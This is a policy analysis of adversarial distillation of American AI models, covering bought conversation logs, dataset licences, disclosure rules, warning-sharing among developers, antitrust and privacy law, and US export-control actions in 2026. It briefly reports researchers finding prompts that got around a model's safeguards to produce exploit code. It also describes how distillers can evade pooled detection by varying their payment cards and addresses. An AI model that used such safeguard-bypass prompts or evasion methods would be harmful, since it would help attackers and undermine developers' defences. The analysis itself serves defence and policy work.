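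Both reviews are good evidence that Chinese organisations store and reuse American models' answers. They are weaker evidence of how much this happens, because they rely largely on what people chose to publish, and a company hiding a campaign is unlikely to publish its methods. In most of the cases described, the researchers queried the teacher model themselves, so the reviews offer little evidence of how often organisations share or sell the answers they collect.

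### Conversations for sale

In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reported that foreign actors had been buying logs of conversations between legitimate users and Western models. The article names no seller, buyer or price. Qian also thought some Chinese proxies might sell their customers' conversations. The trade is therefore plausible, but there is little public evidence of its size.

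A distiller would have good reason to buy conversations. Suppose a company offers a coding assistant built on Claude, and 20,000 people each send it 25 requests a day. In 58 days the company accumulates about 29 million exchanges, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to the operators affiliated with Alibaba. The requests all come from real programmers doing their own work, so Anthropic would see no fraudulent accounts or repeated prompts. The company could sell the records to several buyers.

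Bought records also have drawbacks for a distiller, which cannot choose the questions and so may have to discard most of the exchanges to find the difficult ones it needs. It also gets only what the original customer saw. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has made its models summarise their reasoning before responding, which makes the answers less useful for training. Because customers never receive the full reasoning, they can't sell it, even in sales that Anthropic never hears about. However, honest customers lose a way of checking how Claude reached its answer.

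### Kimi's answers in an American model

American companies also train on other developers' outputs. On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, led by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling. The company disclosed in its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), that it had used synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

News reports differed on when the Kimi data was used in training. Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, called it early training data, while Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) placed it in the final phase. Both descriptions are partly right. Inkling first learned from 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The Kimi data was used at the start of the next stage, post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Thinking Machines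 Lab says this first step took a small fraction of the computing power, and that most went to reinforcement learning afterwards.

This was ordinary distillation, since Moonshot's slightly modified MIT licence for Kimi K2.5 does not forbid it. That also makes it a poor example of American hypocrisy, although it does show that serious American developers find other models' answers useful for getting started.

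Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, Inkling may have indirectly gained some of Claude's abilities, under a licence that Anthropic never agreed to. Nobody has shown that this happened. According to Military Times, Moonshot has denied using distillation to build a later model, Kimi K3. A developer that downloads an open-weight model cannot easily find out which other models contributed to it.

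### Removal requests

A developer that finds its model's answers on Hugging Face can ask the site to remove them. The usual legal tool in the United States is a copyright takedown notice. Hosts have a strong reason to comply quickly, because doing so protects them from liability. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the material infringes copyright, and can be liable for knowingly misrepresenting this. Purely machine-written answers have no human author, so the developer would struggle to make that statement honestly. The developer can still point out that the uploader broke its terms, but the host never agreed to those terms and may leave the dataset up.

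A host that agrees to a takedown request can delete its own copy and discipline the uploader, but it has no power over people who have already downloaded the file. If 5,000 people have downloaded it and one in a thousand uploads it again, the developer has five new copies to find. Some may be on sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which has less reason to help an American developer.

Removing a dataset is most useful in the first hours, before many people have noticed it. Removal also hinders research, because academics use collections like WildChat to study how people use chatbots and when models give harmful answers. A developer could preserve some of this research by asking the host to limit access to approved researchers, but would then have to trust the host's checks.

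### Dataset licences

The publisher of a dataset sets its licence, and may have different interests from the teacher model's developer. Stanford limited Alpaca to non-commercial use partly because OpenAI forbids using its outputs to train competing models. OpenOrca's publishers released answers from OpenAI's models under the permissive MIT licence. That licence does not cancel OpenAI's ban, which still binds OpenAI's customers but not someone who only downloads the dataset.

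A stricter licence, such as Alpaca's with Stanford's non-commercial condition, may bind only people who agreed to it if the answers aren't protected by copyright. OpenAI's model wrote the answers, but OpenAI isn't a party to the licence and would have difficulty enforcing it.

The LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset comes closest to allowing a recall. Users must accept an agreement before downloading it, may not give it to anyone else, and must delete every copy if the publisher asks. The publisher knows which accounts accepted the agreement and can send them that request. But it cannot inspect users' computers to confirm deletion, and anyone who got the file from one of those users never accepted the agreement. Deleting the file would not change any model already trained on it.

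### Bans on selling conversations

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to help a third party train a competing model. This covers a customer who knows that a buyer wants its conversations for that purpose, but a customer can avoid knowing by selling to a data broker. Forbidding all sales of outputs would cover sales to brokers, but it would also stop a translation agency from selling translations made with the model. A narrower ban could cover only bulk sales of prompts paired with their answers. The agency could still sell its translations, but a distiller could not buy the paired examples it needs.

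How well this deters a sale depends on what the customer would lose. At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per exchange, the coding company's 29 million exchanges would earn about $29,000 per buyer. A company whose product runs on Claude would be foolish to risk its access for that. A start-up about to close has no future access to protect, and its records may be among the few things it has left to sell. Even if Anthropic proved that the start-up broke its contract, the broker and the eventual buyer would still have the data.

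Privacy law restricts some of the same sales. A US Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 forbids American companies to sell Chinese buyers large collections of sensitive personal data, including health data on more than 10,000 people. It could block the sale of a medical chatbot's records, but probably not that of a file of programming questions with the names removed.

Regulators can sometimes go further and order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Such an order works when the company is within the regulator's jurisdiction and keeps the model on its own servers, but it would have little effect on an open-weight model that people around the world have already copied.

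### Duties to disclose training data

Disclosure rules apply to the student model's developer, whom the other measures often miss. The EU's AI Act requires developers that put general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of their training content. The official form includes a question about which models on the market generated any synthetic data. An honest answer would give the teacher model's developer evidence that is otherwise hard to get.

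A developer may write very little on the EU form, as Thinking Machines Lab did for Inkling. Its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) states that "internal models and third party models" helped to produce the data, but names none of them. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) is no more specific. The company publicly announced its use of Kimi K2.5 on the same day, but people who read only the EU form would not learn of it.

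California's training-data law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* accordingly confirms in one sentence that the company used synthetic data. The software developer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the document (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

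Regulators could require developers to name the models that generated their synthetic data and to record where each dataset came from. An honest developer could comply for data it generated or bought, but not for model-written text collected in a web crawl. A developer that had bought stolen conversations would have a reason to lie, and a regulator would need access to its training files or testimony from a former employee to prove that it had. The requirements would not apply to military users who never offer their models to the public.

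China could regulate the buyers and collectors that American contracts do not bind. Chinese developers have recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins, one person told Reuters. The ministry did not comment. In January, eight Chinese agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports distillation for industrial uses, so a broad ban seems unlikely. But the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models, so the government could restrict bought or fraudulently collected data while still encouraging the technique.

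## Sharing warnings among developers and with government

Suppose a distiller controls 300 accounts, 100 at each of three developers. Each developer has only enough staff to investigate clusters of more than 150 accounts that appear to have the same owner, so none of them investigates. If they combine their data and find that the accounts all use the same payment cards, they will see a single cluster of 300, which is large enough to investigate.

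Each developer could instead lower its threshold to 90 accounts, but this could require many more investigations. Suppose each developer has 40 clusters of between 90 and 150 accounts, and 39 of them belong to universities, companies and other honest customers. The three developers would then carry out 120 investigations to find three pieces of one campaign. Pooling avoids most of these investigations but creates other false alarms. A university with 60 accounts at each developer becomes a cluster of 180, so the developers need a higher threshold for pooled data or a second sign, such as identical prompts. Pooling also fails if a distiller uses different payment cards and internet addresses at each developer, because nothing links the accounts and they still appear as three clusters of 100.

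### What a warning contains

A useful warning might report that 100 accounts opened in one week, paid with four cards, sent requests from one range of internet addresses and asked for mathematical proofs at the same times each night. The recipient can search its own records for each of these signs. The sender could instead share only its conclusion, such as that a particular company controls the accounts. A small developer without investigators can act on a conclusion more quickly but cannot check it. Sending the evidence with the conclusion is better, unless the evidence would reveal how the sender detects campaigns.

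Behaviour is weak evidence on its own. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every distillation method it describes also has harmless uses.

Before sending a warning, the developer should remove whatever the recipient doesn't need, which usually includes names, email addresses and the text of prompts. It can replace a card number with a code calculated from the number, so that two developers who see the same card get the same code. A simple code is easy to break, though. Anyone who knows the first six digits of a 16-digit card, which identify the issuing bank, has only nine left to guess, because the last digit is calculated from the others, and a computer can quickly try all billion possibilities. Developers can prevent this by having a neutral party calculate the codes with a secret key. They may also need help from their payment companies, since many developers never see full card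 numbers.

The sender should state how confident it is and whether it saw the evidence itself. A recipient might only watch the accounts after a low-confidence warning, but limit them after a high-confidence one while it checks its own records. Suppose developer A warns B, B closes some accounts as a precaution, and C hears from both. Unless B says that it is relying on A's evidence, C may think that the two reached the same conclusion independently. The corroboration that Anthropic cited in February 2026 is much stronger if the other companies had their own evidence.

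Developers also need to agree on how recipients may use a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses for information that its members exchange, including detecting threats, preparing for incidents and improving monitoring. All nine are for safety and security, so a sales team can't use a warning to win over a rival's customers. None of them mentions banning a customer, so it is unclear whether a member may close an account based on a warning alone.

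Recipients of a warning should report what they find. If developer A warns others about four payment cards, and developer B discovers that the cards belong to a school that bought accounts for its pupils, everyone who received the warning needs to know. Somebody has to keep a list of recipients and send them corrections. Each sign of distillation listed in a warning also needs an expiry date, because an internet address that a distiller used in March may belong to someone else by June.

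### The Frontier Model Forum

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April that the three developers had begun sharing information to detect adversarial distillation, according to people familiar with the matter. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, all six members signed a broader agreement to exchange information about risks from the most advanced models.

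That agreement covers model weaknesses, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* does not mention distillation, but its description of threats includes attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, the people behind them and their methods. That description fits fraudulent accounts well, but less so a customer who signs up honestly and later trains a competing model, especially since the Forum says the agreement is meant to manage risks to national security and public safety, not lost sales.

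Three of the six members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also run large cloud platforms, so the Forum includes some of the intermediaries that distillers use. But it doesn't include every target. *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum director's June testimony to a House subcommittee, lists the same six members (Meserole, 2026). They do not include xAI, whose Grok models Moonshot also distilled, according to the agencies.

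The Forum has published little about results. In February 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and that this had helped make their models safer. In May the Forum called its first year "promising" but did not say how many warnings were shared, accounts closed or campaigns stopped. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, whose latest entry dates from 31 July, lists the February brief on distillation methods but no report on what sharing had achieved against them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already found it unclear how exactly the agreement was being implemented and used.

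Some secrecy is reasonable, because knowing which signs the developers compare would help distillers evade detection. But the Forum could safely publish how many warnings led another member to find a campaign it had missed. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the members' channel works. Bloomberg's April reporting suggests that members shared little about distillation through it at first. Just Security recounts that companies were limiting what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

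### Warnings to and from government

White House officials promised in memorandum NSTM-4 to tell American developers which foreign actors were attempting large-scale distillation and what tactics they used, and to help companies coordinate their defences. The clearest public result is the agencies' September advisory, but a public document cannot list the payment cards and addresses used in a live campaign without alerting the people running it. Officials may have shared such details privately, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

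Developers can warn the government through private channels. Meserole told the subcommittee that many developers have voluntary arrangements with the government, including with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI, for example, reported its suspicions about Alibaba users to the government.

Several proposals would go further. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security. In April 2026 The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that a draft of the Model Theft Act and a House China committee report both encouraged setting up a centre for distillation threats with the government's help. The version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved would create a voluntary, confidential channel for developers of closed models to report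 to the Commerce Department. Just Security presumes that information would also flow back to developers.

Having developers report to Commerce has a drawback, because the department also enforces export controls and a developer that reports a campaign may be admitting that it served someone it was not allowed to serve. Pilots in the United States can report safety problems to NASA, which cannot fine them, instead of to the aviation regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, likewise treats the choice between a regulator and another agency as an important part of the design. But Commerce needs evidence to decide which distillers to penalise. IAPS points out that the bill does not expressly let the department pass reports to other agencies, and recommends adding that power.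 Sharing reports would make them more useful but might make developers more reluctant to send them.

Meserole argued against building new channels because existing relationships are quicker to use. His organisation runs one of the existing channels, so it has an interest in the outcome, but a new centre would need months to recruit members and agree on rules. The government has created a centre for a related problem. Its Gold Eagle clearinghouse, described in Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, collects and checks software flaws discovered with AI. Gold Eagle could not simply take on distillation warnings, because they concern particular customers, whereas a software flaw is usually the same for everyone who runs the program.

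It is also unclear which agency would lead. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommends the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already exchanges threat information with other industries. But the White House left that agency out of its AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

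### How banks share warnings

American banks have had a centre for sharing warnings about attacks, FS-ISAC, since 1999. It now serves thousands of financial firms in many countries, and its fees depend on a firm's size. A member can submit a warning without revealing its name to other members, which matters to a bank that wants to hide an attack from competitors. The sender marks each warning with a colour that determines who may see it. Red limits it to the people who received it, amber to their organisations and sometimes their clients, and green to the wider community.

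Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act separately lets banks exchange information about customers they suspect of money laundering and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Each bank must first register with the Treasury, check that the other bank has registered too, and keep the information confidential. A bank may use the information to decide whether to open or keep an account.

| Arrangement | Who can take part | What it covers | Legal protection |
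|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | six members in June 2026 | model weaknesses, threats, dangerous capabilities | contract and antitrust safeguards among members |
| FS-ISAC | financial firms of all sizes | cyber threats and defences | the 2015 cybersecurity law, where it applies |
| Section 314(b) | registered financial institutions | customers suspected of money laundering or terrorist financing | its own immunity from lawsuits |
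| Model Theft Act channel (proposed) | developers of closed models | extraction campaigns, reported to Commerce | confidentiality, but no antitrust or privacy provisions |

Section 314(b) is the closer model for distillation because developers, like banks, want to know whether a customer is using several of them for a forbidden purpose. Developers have nothing equivalent. Their incentives also differ, since banks must by law look for money laundering, while no law requires developers to look for distillation.

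A distillation centre that relied on federal money could be affected by changes in that support, as happened with MS-ISAC, a similar centre for state and local governments that the federal government long supported. Those governments are now taking on more responsibility for their own defences after those changes, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Relying on members' fees instead might price out the smallest developers.

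### Antitrust and privacy law

The Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decide separately to refuse to serve the hypothetical ChainCo, there is no agreement to challenge. If they agree that none of them will serve it, ChainCo could call this a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn without weighing its benefits. A warning should therefore leave each recipient to decide for itself and contain no prices, product plans or general customer lists.

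Narrow sharing within those limits is probably lawful. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Just Security expects courts to accept similar exchanges about distillation, but only after examining each case, and it predicts that company lawyers will limit sharing until the agencies give clearer guidance. The author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has asked both agencies for a new statement. In June, Meserole was still asking for guidance on antitrust and export control law, and said clarity on distillation would be especially valuable.

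A new statement would reassure the lawyers, but the agencies could withdraw it later, and it would not bind a court in a lawsuit by an excluded customer. Just Security therefore also recommends that Congress write an exemption into law. Critics could reasonably worry that the exemption would cover more than warnings. The same companies are discussing whether to slow AI development together, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says such coordination raises significant antitrust issues because it could restrict output or innovation. An exemption limited to named types of evidence about extraction campaigns would be easier to defend.

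Privacy law limits what evidence developers can share. Under European law, an internet address or a coded card number can be personal data if someone can link it to a person. A developer can argue that it has a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but it must share no more than it needs and give people a way to correct mistakes. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts some communications providers from disclosing their customers' messages. Its rules for account records are less strict, especially when a provider gives them to another company rather than to the government. Whether the Act applies to an AI developer may depend on the service, but its stricter treatment of messages is another reason to leave prompts out of a warning.

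### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has already removed many of these obstacles to sharing warnings about cyberattacks. The 2015 Act protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of a cybersecurity threat in the way it prescribes, and exempts such exchanges between companies from antitrust law. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists.

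The Act does not mention distillation, so its protection depends on whether a campaign counts as a cybersecurity threat. The definition covers unauthorised efforts to harm the security or confidentiality of a computer system or the information in it, but excludes conduct that solely breaks a consumer term of service or licence. There is a good case that the definition covers a campaign that uses stolen identities and evades blocks to extract hidden reasoning, because it involves fraud and confidential information. It probably does not cover a customer who openly pays for ordinary answers and trains a rival model on them, since the system worked as intended and the customer only broke a contract. Coverage of cases between these two is uncertain enough that a cautious lawyer would not rely on the Act.

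To get the Act's protection from lawsuits, companies generally have to send reports to the government through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, so a report to Commerce under the Model Theft Act would need its own protection.

The 2015 Act may also expire. It originally ran until 30 September 2025 and has lapsed twice since, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, an extension that 35 business associations support, but that a July vote to begin debate in the Senate failed 50 to 46. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports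 that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision about speech.

If the Act lapsed again, developers could still share warnings, but the Act would no longer protect new exchanges. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but the definition alone would not settle whether the Act covers distillation.

### How sharing goes wrong

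A developer can benefit from others' warnings without sending any. Investigating a campaign costs money, and a warning reveals the sender's weaknesses to rivals. A developer may even benefit when distillers spend their time on a competitor. Members of a sharing group could count how many warnings each one sends, but a member may send few only because few distillers have targeted it. A campaign later found to have targeted several members would give better evidence of free-riding if one of them had known about it for weeks without warning the others.

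Legal protection does not guarantee that organizations will share warnings. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Officials blamed much of the fall on one federal agency that stopped contributing. A sharing arrangement with six members would be even more vulnerable to one withdrawing.

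Wrongful bans do the most harm when developers share them. Suppose 100,000 honest customers use all three developers, and each developer wrongly bans one customer in 1,000. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three ban a given customer is one in a billion, so almost certainly nobody loses access everywhere. If each developer automatically copies the others' bans, a single mistake bans a customer from all three, and about 300 customers lose access everywhere. Real mistakes overlap because developers look for similar signs, but copying bans still makes the harm much worse. The developers could detect copied mistakes by counting customers who lose accounts with several developers within a few days and later win an appeal. If the first developer reverses its ban while the others keep theirs, corrections are not reaching them.

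Small developers may never receive the warnings. The Frontier Model Forum has required members to support its safety work financially for at least three years, and its *Our mission* defines the models that count for membership as those that outperform every model widely deployed for at least a year. A start-up with a good coding model may meet neither condition, yet its answers could be useful to a distiller whom the larger developers have blocked. The effect of exclusion would be clear if such a company found a campaign using cards or addresses that Forum members had been warning each other about for weeks. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing with other developers of advanced models. It could also send small developers a limited set of warning signs without requiring membership, though each additional recipient makes a leak to the distillers more likely.

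## Restricting access by government order: frontier models and computing power

A developer that receives a warning still decides whom to serve. A government can take over that decision by requiring a licence for access to the teacher model or for the computing power used to train the student. The US Commerce Department tried both in 2026. In June it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two models, but withdrew the order 18 days later. In November it restricted the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that rule is still in force.

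Blocking access to the teacher model stops a distiller from collecting new answers, but the distiller can still train on those it already has. Limiting computing power hinders that training, because training a large model takes advanced chips. Such limits don't prevent the distiller from collecting answers, which anyone can do from an ordinary computer.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

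On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

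Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. His stated reason did not include distillation, although the order stopped distillers along with everyone else.

The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. With these prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, Chinese intelligence could have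 got the same help from Kimi, a Chinese model.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to these models, what Anthropic would have to do to regain access, and whether Commerce had consulted other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that Commerce had held no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

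Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and adequate safeguards against diversion. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

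By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique reported by Amazon over 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious misuse and advance copies of its threat reports. Lutnick's June letter mentions both the safeguards and the promises to cooperate, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

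### Whether a question to Claude is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

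Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions cited in the letter. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, which makes it an odd basis for excluding civilians from other countries, such as Canada. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Even if these provisions covered the models, Commerce would have to show that answering a question is an export. An Anthropic engineer who emails Claude's parameters to Singapore exports them. Giving them to a foreign colleague in California is a "deemed export", because the law treats releasing technology to a foreigner as sending it to that person's country. A customer who asks Claude a question receives only an answer and never sees the parameters. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules,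 and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

Because of this distinction between items and services, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could still rent time on the same chips in Malaysia, or query a model that an American developer had trained on thousands of them.

Commerce could argue that distillation makes using a model nearly equivalent to obtaining it. Harvard Law Review doubts this would work. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The argument for applying the rule to distillation is weaker still, because a distiller does not recover the teacher's parameters. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests treating a model's individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information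 needed to develop controlled goods. That might cover instructions for a missile part, but not the mathematical proofs and ordinary programs that distillers mostly collect.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, so developers still do not know whether the government can issue another like it.

The Biden administration had taken a different approach in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explained that the rule required a licence to export the parameters of the most advanced closed models. It would have applied to someone copying Claude's parameters, but not to someone collecting its answers. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026.

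### The chip rule of November 2026

Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), released the new rule on 16 November. It took effect when it was published three days later, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. The rule followed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

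The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides covered companies with an aggregate total processing performance of more than 12 million. Covered companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips exceed the threshold, as do 223 of its newer B300s.

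The threshold applies to all covered customers together. If a data centre in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to the hypothetical ChainCo, whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and 300 to a developer in Beijing, the total is 800 and the supplier needs a licence. If the 300 went to TrioCo instead, only ChainCo's 500 would count, because TrioCo has three unrelated Chinese shareholders but no parent. A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading one job over several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. It could still run separate jobs in unconnected data centres.

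Suppliers must find out whom the data centre serves. BIS expects them to obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. These checks are broader than the ultimate-parent test, so they might reveal TrioCo's shareholders even though its chips don't count. If a data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

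A data centre that begins renting to Chinese companies above the threshold needs authorisation even for chips it installed years ago. Data centres already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports it to BIS.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or other penalties, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*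 (2026).

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because it applies only to exported chips. It would not stop a Chinese developer that cannot rent 800 H100s in Malaysia from renting them in Virginia.

### What a distiller can train below the threshold

The chip rule targets training capacity, but a distiller can do a great deal of training with 757 H100s, the largest number below the threshold. The table estimates how long these chips would take to train a 72-billion-parameter model, the size of the student in the Shanghai experiment. The estimates assume 2,000 tokens per answer, six operations per parameter per token, and chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

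| Training | Tokens | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples | 21.5 million | about half a minute |
| The 28.8 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba | 57.6 billion | about a day |
| A new model, on as many tokens as Inkling's initial training | 45 trillion | about two years |

The threshold thus seriously hinders training a large model from scratch, but barely affects training an existing model on collected answers. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because the student has to generate many attempts at each problem. A developer that uses Claude to grade those attempts could find the threshold restrictive even though it collects few answers.

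The rule may sometimes affect access to teacher models. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets it as covering a data centre's customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. An American developer that serves Chinese-owned subsidiaries from a data centre in Singapore could be such a customer. But a subsidiary that collects 10,000 answers a day uses a tiny fraction of the capacity of 758 chips, so the rule is unlikely to interrupt the collection.

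### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the agency restrict foreign adversaries' remote use of controlled technology, including AI chips, through cloud services. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when the chip rule came out, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

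A company that challenges the chip rule can ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power. BIS also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements contestable. The Act would give the new rule a firmer legal basis, but it would probably not cover questions to Claude unless Commerce also made the model a controlled item.

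| Measure | Effect on collecting answers | Effect on training the student | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June directive | stopped it for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | none | withdrawn 30 June |
| Diffusion Rule's control on parameters | none | none | never enforced; removed in November |
| November chip rule | little or none | limits large training runs outside China and the United States | in force since 19 November |
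| Remote Access Security Act | probably none on its own | clearer authority to limit rented chips | bill, not law |

### Government licensing or company discretion

Anthropic refuses to sell to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, but OpenAI and Google have sold to it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that these sales show the weakness of letting companies choose their customers, which it says the government went back to doing after June. A licensing rule would apply to all three developers, and officials may know things about a customer's owners that a developer cannot find out.

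Licensing rules based on countries and named companies are easy to get around. The Atlantic Council points to spyware makers, which set up subsidiaries abroad when one country restricted their exports. It recommends requiring every reseller and business customer in the chain of sale to disclose its owners.

Developers see the traffic and can close one suspicious account in minutes, whereas the June order cut off every user of two models because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans in time. A ban by nationality would also do little against distillers, who could pay to use Americans' identities, and it would cut off honest customers in Canada and Japan.

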